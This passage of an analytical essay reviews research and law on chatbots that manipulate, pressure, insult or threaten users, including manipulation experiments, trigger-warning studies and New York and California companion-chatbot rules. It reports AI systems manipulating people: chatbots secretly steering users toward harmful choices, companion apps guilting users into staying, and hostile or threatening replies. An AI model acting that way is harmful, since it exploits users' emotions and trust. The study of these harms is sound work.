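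Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with people believing or doing what it wanted. Changes of belief were more common when the chatbot tried to make people distrust their surroundings or to malign another group. The chatbot may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting, so these results don't show that such appeals backfire. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many such links without correcting for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance. The fear was presumably about what would happen if the participant took the wrong side on a policy, rather than fear of the chatbot.

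*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) tests emotional pressure as a separate condition, in which a chatbot's replies stress fear, scarcity or a deadline. The study's 120 participants did not know the researchers were trying to manipulate them, so the experiment can't show whether such pressure works on people who recognise it.

An experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. About half used an interface that marked manipulative replies, explained the tactics and showed the chatbot's possible goal. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without the interface.

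This suggests that people can resist manipulation much better once they can see it. But the interface disclosed the tactics and the aims together, and the tactics included flattery and false authority as well as emotional pressure. The result therefore doesn't show whether people stopped feeling the emotional pressure or felt it and ignored it. The markings were also unusually good, because the interface had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human readers.

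### From being upset to giving in

These experiments don't rule out the worrying possibility that some people would give in to threats they know are simulated. People who know that a chatbot has no mind can still find its abuse upsetting. Emotions prepare people to act, and if Scarantino is right, people who disbelieve a threat hold back from acting but still have the motive. A company or a criminal could use a program to send millions of threats, adapt each one to what the recipient has told it, and keep whatever wording works best. Even if only one recipient in a thousand gave in, the scheme might be profitable.

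Feelings about known simulations can sometimes change behaviour. In virtual versions of Milgram's experiment, some participants stopped giving shocks early or hinted at the right answers, apparently out of concern for a victim they knew was artificial.

Helping someone who seems to be in pain is still quite different from obeying someone who threatens you. The people who stopped early were defying the experimenter, so their feelings made them less obedient. Many may also have thought that stopping was the decent thing to do, whereas few people think they ought to pay a blackmailer.

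Arguments, emotional pressure and threats also work in different ways. An argument can change what people believe no matter who makes it. Emotional pressure makes people feel bad about refusing. A threat makes them expect bad consequences if they refuse. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices. A threat doesn't restrict the choices of someone who knows it is empty, so if it works at all, it must work as emotional pressure.

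We can therefore learn little about simulated threats from the evidence that AI can out-argue debaters. The experiments on hidden aims don't settle the question either. People followed bad advice partly because they thought the adviser was on their side, and they resisted more when they learned otherwise. A blackmailer states the demand openly and doesn't pretend to be friendly, so the recipient already has much of the information that helped people resist in those experiments.

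The reply also has limits, because a chatbot can combine the three, for example by giving a frightened user a plausible but false explanation of how it could reach her employer. If she believes the explanation, she no longer knows that the threat is simulated and weighs it as she would a real one. The research on false claims suggests that a machine may be better at convincing people that a threat is real than at getting them to obey one they know is fake.

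There is no evidence that feeling upset by a threat they know is empty leads people to give something up to meet a demand. Jessie's users knew that it couldn't grab them, but they gave up almost nothing by staying a little longer. Participants in the donation experiment had something real to give up, but they faced no threat and didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. Slater's participants had strong feelings about what they knew was a simulation, but nobody used those feelings to demand anything from them.

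An experimenter could test this step by giving every participant $10 and making clear that a chatbot has no access to the money. The chatbot would then ask each participant to give up $2, threatening to take the whole $10 from some if they refused and asking the others politely. The polite version is necessary because some people will pay to be agreeable or because they think the experimenter wants them to. Participants would rate their fear, guilt and anger before deciding, and estimate how likely it was that the chatbot could take the money.

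If more people paid after the threat, even among those who had put the chance at zero, they would have responded to something other than the expected loss. To test whether that was emotion, the experimenter could make half of the participants wait ten minutes before deciding. If fear or guilt drove the payments, fewer people should pay in the group that waited, because they would have had time to calm down.

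The experimenter could also test whether it matters that the threat comes from a machine by having a human write every message and varying only the label. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) shows that such a label can be convincing even with money at stake. Participants bargained with human players, some of whom were labelled as AI. When asked afterwards whether they had doubted the label, only 204 of the 2,227 people who answered said they had.

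## Whether warnings and reminders protect people

A company can try to protect people from a chatbot's threats by telling them that they are talking to an AI, telling them that its words are fiction, or stopping it from producing the threats. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is the cheapest option, and New York and California now require it in some form. But O'Brien, Roose and Reddy all knew that they were using an AI, so they would have learned nothing new from such a notice.

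### What each measure can change

An AI notice corrects the belief that a person is typing. Some Replika users thought the company's employees were writing to them. An employee might be able to find out where they live, so a notice could remove a good reason for fear. It could also reduce anger, which was weaker in Ludlage's experiment when people knew the rude party was a chatbot. But users still wouldn't know whether the app can use their camera, and a notice does nothing to reduce anger at the company.

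Character.AI, an app on which people design characters and role-play with them, goes further than telling users that they are talking to an AI. According to Voinea and colleagues, the box where users type carries a warning that "everything Characters say is made up". An AI notice alone leaves open whether the words are true, because AI systems often produce accurate information. With this warning, if a character claims to be standing outside the user's house, the user has been told that the claim is made up.

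The warning can't be literally true, because characters also state correct facts, such as Charles's loan. Once a threat contains one accurate detail, the reader has to work out which sentences the warning covers. The warning also applies only to words, but a character connected to someone's email could make up a threat and then carry it out.

A frightened person most needs to know what the software can access and whom it can contact, and neither notice includes this. A sentence such as "This chatbot can't send messages or use your camera" would help, provided the company kept the sentence accurate as it added features.

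Insults are harder to soften with a notice. Once someone has read a remark about her face, knowing that no one meant it makes little difference if she half believes it herself. Fiction labels on pictures removed only a small part of the emotion, and those labels at least gave people a reason to think that nobody had been injured.

Preventing the output works regardless of what anyone believes, but it disappoints people who want to be frightened. A filter that blocks "I know you're alone" would protect the woman looking up train times but spoil the story that Charles asked for. The company would do better to block such lines only when the user hasn't requested them, though software can misjudge whether they have. Voinea and colleagues note that automated monitoring often struggles with sarcasm, idioms and meanings that depend on context.

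### Warnings before upsetting material

Psychologists have studied a related kind of notice, the content warning or trigger warning, which tells people that they are about to see something upsetting. It is meant to help them prepare themselves or decide not to look. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the experiments on whether this works. The search found 407 articles, according to The Mental Elf, and 12 reports met the criteria, according to Life in Mind.

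The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarises studies of warnings. In five studies, people who read a warning were more anxious before the material appeared than people who didn't. In nine studies, warnings made no difference to how distressed, afraid or anxious people felt after seeing the material. In five studies, people with a warning looked at the material about as often as people without one. Warnings also didn't change comprehension in the three studies that measured it.

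Bridgland and colleagues are more cautious than this summary about whether warnings lead people to avoid material. They call the findings mixed, and in some circumstances warnings made people more likely to look. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* describes an experiment in which people chose between articles with and without a warning, and more often picked those with one.

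The warnings made people uneasy in advance without making them calmer afterwards, and few people seem to have used them to avoid what followed. Giving people that choice may justify the unease, but a company is mistaken if it assumes that a warning has prepared its users.

These results apply only partly to chatbots. A content warning describes material as upsetting, not as unreal, and may come before a true account of an assault. The failure of such warnings to reduce distress is therefore no evidence about whether disbelief reduces it. Bridgland and colleagues also included only warnings that the material might stir up memories or emotions connected with past experiences. They excluded general warnings, such as film age ratings, and would presumably have excluded Character.AI's notice too.

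Content warnings and reminders also differ in timing. A person reads a content warning before the material, when she can still turn back. A reminder arrives during a conversation and is about the speaker, not upcoming material. It gives her nothing in particular to dread, so it may not raise her anxiety about what comes next, as a content warning can. If a character has already frightened her, the reminder might even be a relief.

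A content warning would suit Charles, who could read it before his horror story began. It does not help against a threat that nobody requested, because if a company's software could predict such a message well enough to warn the user, it could withhold the message instead.

### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions covers users of all ages. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the operator must tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state's attorney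 general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law themselves.

Some descriptions make the notice sound stronger than it is. In Higley's (2026) interview *Ask the expert*, the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo says it also tells users that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That wording isn't in section 1702. It comes from a separate bill on the New York State Senate's website, and that bill would require it to appear in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. The extra wording would address whether the speaker can hate anyone, which matters more to somebody reading an insult than whether the speaker is human.

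California took a narrower approach in SB 243, which its governor signed in October 2025. An early version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required reminders for every user at the start and every three hours. The final text, printed in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human. It requires repeated reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors. Customer service bots and most video game characters don't count as companion chatbots.

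California has replaced the part about minors. On September 10, 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, whose main part is known as Adam's Law. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill. The table compares the rules on reminders, using the new law's text from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

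| | New York | California, 2026 | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets repeated reminders | All users | Users the operator knows are minors | Users under 18, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine ages |
| When | At the start, then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | "Periodically" during extended interactions |
| What the reminder must convey | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human | The child is interacting with an AI, in language suited to a child |

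National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that most of its requirements don't apply until July 1. Since SB 1119 also deletes the three-hour rule, on a plain reading California's children seem to have no required periodic reminder for those six months. Operators could keep sending reminders anyway, and they must still notify users who would otherwise be misled.

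A reminder after three hours would have come too late for Roose, whose exchange with Bing lasted about two hours, and for O'Brien, who met hostility within a handful of questions. New York's opening notice would have reached both of them in time if the law had existed and covered a search engine, but they already knew they were talking to an AI.

Adam's Law puts more weight on prevention. By default, it limits a child's use of a companion chatbot to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and it turns off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be sentient or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in a child, or discouraging a child from taking breaks. If Jessie's user were 15, the rule about breaks would cover most of Jessie's farewell replies. The ban on claims of emotion also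 removes messages that could undermine reminders, since one sentence every few hours is unlikely to outweigh several hundred messages in which the chatbot says it is lonely.

The list includes excessive flattery but not threats or insults. Gemini's message to Reddy would probably have fallen under the item on encouraging self-harm if it had gone to a child through a companion chatbot. For "I'm outside your house", a prosecutor would have to rely on operators' more general duties to assess the risk of severe and reasonably foreseeable emotional harm to children and take measures to reduce it. Independent audits must begin by 2029, but operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

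China also has rules, which came into force in July 2026. Shortly before, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, July 2026) reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing their humanlike custom agents.

### Whether reminders help

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker who supports reminders, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people can know they are using an AI and still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". This resembles Gendler's idea of alief, because the reaction builds while the person's considered belief stays the same. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for replacing one-time disclosures with frequent in-conversation reminders that also mention the system's limits. Voinea and colleagues recommend design features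 that periodically bring users out of the fiction.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, argued against relying on reminders that a chatbot isn't human. Their first point, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become strongly attached anyway.

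They also think reminders could strengthen the attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or turn their classmates against them, and confiding tends to increase closeness. Reminding users that the listener is a machine might therefore encourage them to tell it more, which would also give the company more of their private information.

Their third worry is that reminders could distress users. Some users get real comfort from a companion but are sad that it is artificial, and a reminder can bring up that sadness. For someone with nobody else to talk to, Laestadius says, it may "backfire by making them feel even more alone". In the most extreme cases, they fear that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because users can't meet a nonhuman companion in this world. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message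 expressed a wish to join the chatbot. The message is evidence of this wish, but it doesn't show that a reminder played any part in it.

The first point is somewhat in tension with the other two. If a reminder only repeats what users know, it shouldn't make them sadder or more willing to confide. It can do harm only if people are affected by how much they think about a fact they already accept. That is plausible, since being reminded of a bereavement at a party can hurt. But if bringing the fact to mind can affect people, it might also have the effect that Bores hopes for. Only experiments can settle which of these happens, and to whom.

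Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, and they want research on wording and timing. They infer their predictions of harm from studies of how people become attached and from individual cases.

The experiments already described are only partly relevant. The AI banner that didn't change a chatbot's persuasive effect appeared in conversations about politics, and Kleinert's labels affected closeness between strangers. We can't infer from either how a reminder would affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. A company could test this by randomly assigning its existing users to different reminders and asking them about loneliness and fear over the following weeks.

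Most of the debate about reminders concerns comfort and dependence, and a threat may reverse their effect. Someone who half believes an on-screen stalker is real could be glad to read that no human is there. The same sentence could hurt a lonely man who has just told his AI companion about his divorce. A user who is attached to the companion that threatens her might feel both relief and hurt. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk depends on the subject of the conversation, and suggest pausing reminders at times. A rule that requires reminders at fixed intervals can't account for the subject, though regulators can check compliance with it much more easily.

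### Whether companies are responsible

Reminders leave users to do most of the work of protecting themselves. When California's governor signed the new laws, his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, objected to giving children powerful technology and then expecting them "to defend themselves against it". Voinea and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds for a similar conclusion that includes adults.

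The argument starts from an ordinary duty of care. Someone who makes a thing is morally responsible for harm it contributes to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to reduce it. On this view, the maker can be responsible without intending the harm, and moral blame is separate from legal liability.

Voinea and colleagues then compare three makers of fiction. A novelist decides every word but can't see how people read the book or change the copies they own, so her responsibility is mostly limited to taking reasonable care while writing. The developer of an online game can watch for patterns such as harassment among players and release an update. A chatbot company has less control over each sentence than either of them, but it can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the product at any time. Their example is Replika, whose operator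 reduced the chatbot's capacity for erotic role-play after it had sexually harassed users.

On this account, a company can't avoid responsibility by not looking at its users' conversations, because it can anticipate some kinds of harm without reading them. It may not know which user a jealous character will frighten, but if it releases thousands of jealous characters, it can expect that some will frighten somebody. If responsibility depended on reading conversations, the duty of care would encourage companies either to ignore harm or to read everyone's most private messages.

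One objection is that it seems unfair to blame the company when users are frightened by fiction they chose and helped write. Charles asked for a stalker, and other users handed Replika an imaginary knife to see what would happen.

Voinea and colleagues reply that companies design chatbots to blur the line between fiction and reality, and profit when users become emotionally involved. A message such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" uses the norms of human friendship to bring the user back. Children and people with insecure attachments are especially likely to lose track of what is real.

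This reply is good when the user has become confused, but weaker for simulated threats, whose recipients know the threats aren't real. Voinea and colleagues themselves maintain that many users know they are taking part in a fiction. If a woman is sure that her companion is software and its threats are empty, the company can't have harmed her by convincing her otherwise.

A better answer in her case is that people can choose a fiction without agreeing to everything in it. That applies to the Replika user with the "brother" setting, and to Charles if his stalker uses his real street. It doesn't apply to Reddy, who hadn't chosen a fiction. The company decided what Charles's app would remember and whether a fictional character could use it, so the company is responsible for that part of his fright.

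The objection succeeds in other cases. If the company took reasonable care, an adult who spends an hour getting around the safeguards to obtain the cruellest possible insult has little reason to complain about feeling awful afterwards. On some apps, members of the public write the characters, and a person who designs one to threaten anyone who tries to leave is partly to blame when it does so. But the company is still partly to blame too, because it can see which characters draw complaints and remove them.

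The standard of reasonable care remains vague. Voinea and colleagues recommend testing for faults before release, monitoring afterwards, outside audits, and limits on memory and personalisation where these encourage too much reliance. They do not ask companies to eliminate every harm, but they think a company may have to withdraw a chatbot if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them. An unwanted insult that upsets someone for an evening wouldn't justify withdrawal, but it could justify an update, especially after many complaints.

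The American laws cover much less than this. SB 243 lets a person who suffers an injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if the operator broke one of the law's rules, none of which forbids threatening an adult. Under Adam's Law, a child who claims emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. If a companion chatbot sends a man a threat he didn't request, and he loses a night's sleep despite knowing the threat is empty, Voinea and colleagues could take his complaint seriously, but he would probably have no claim under either law.
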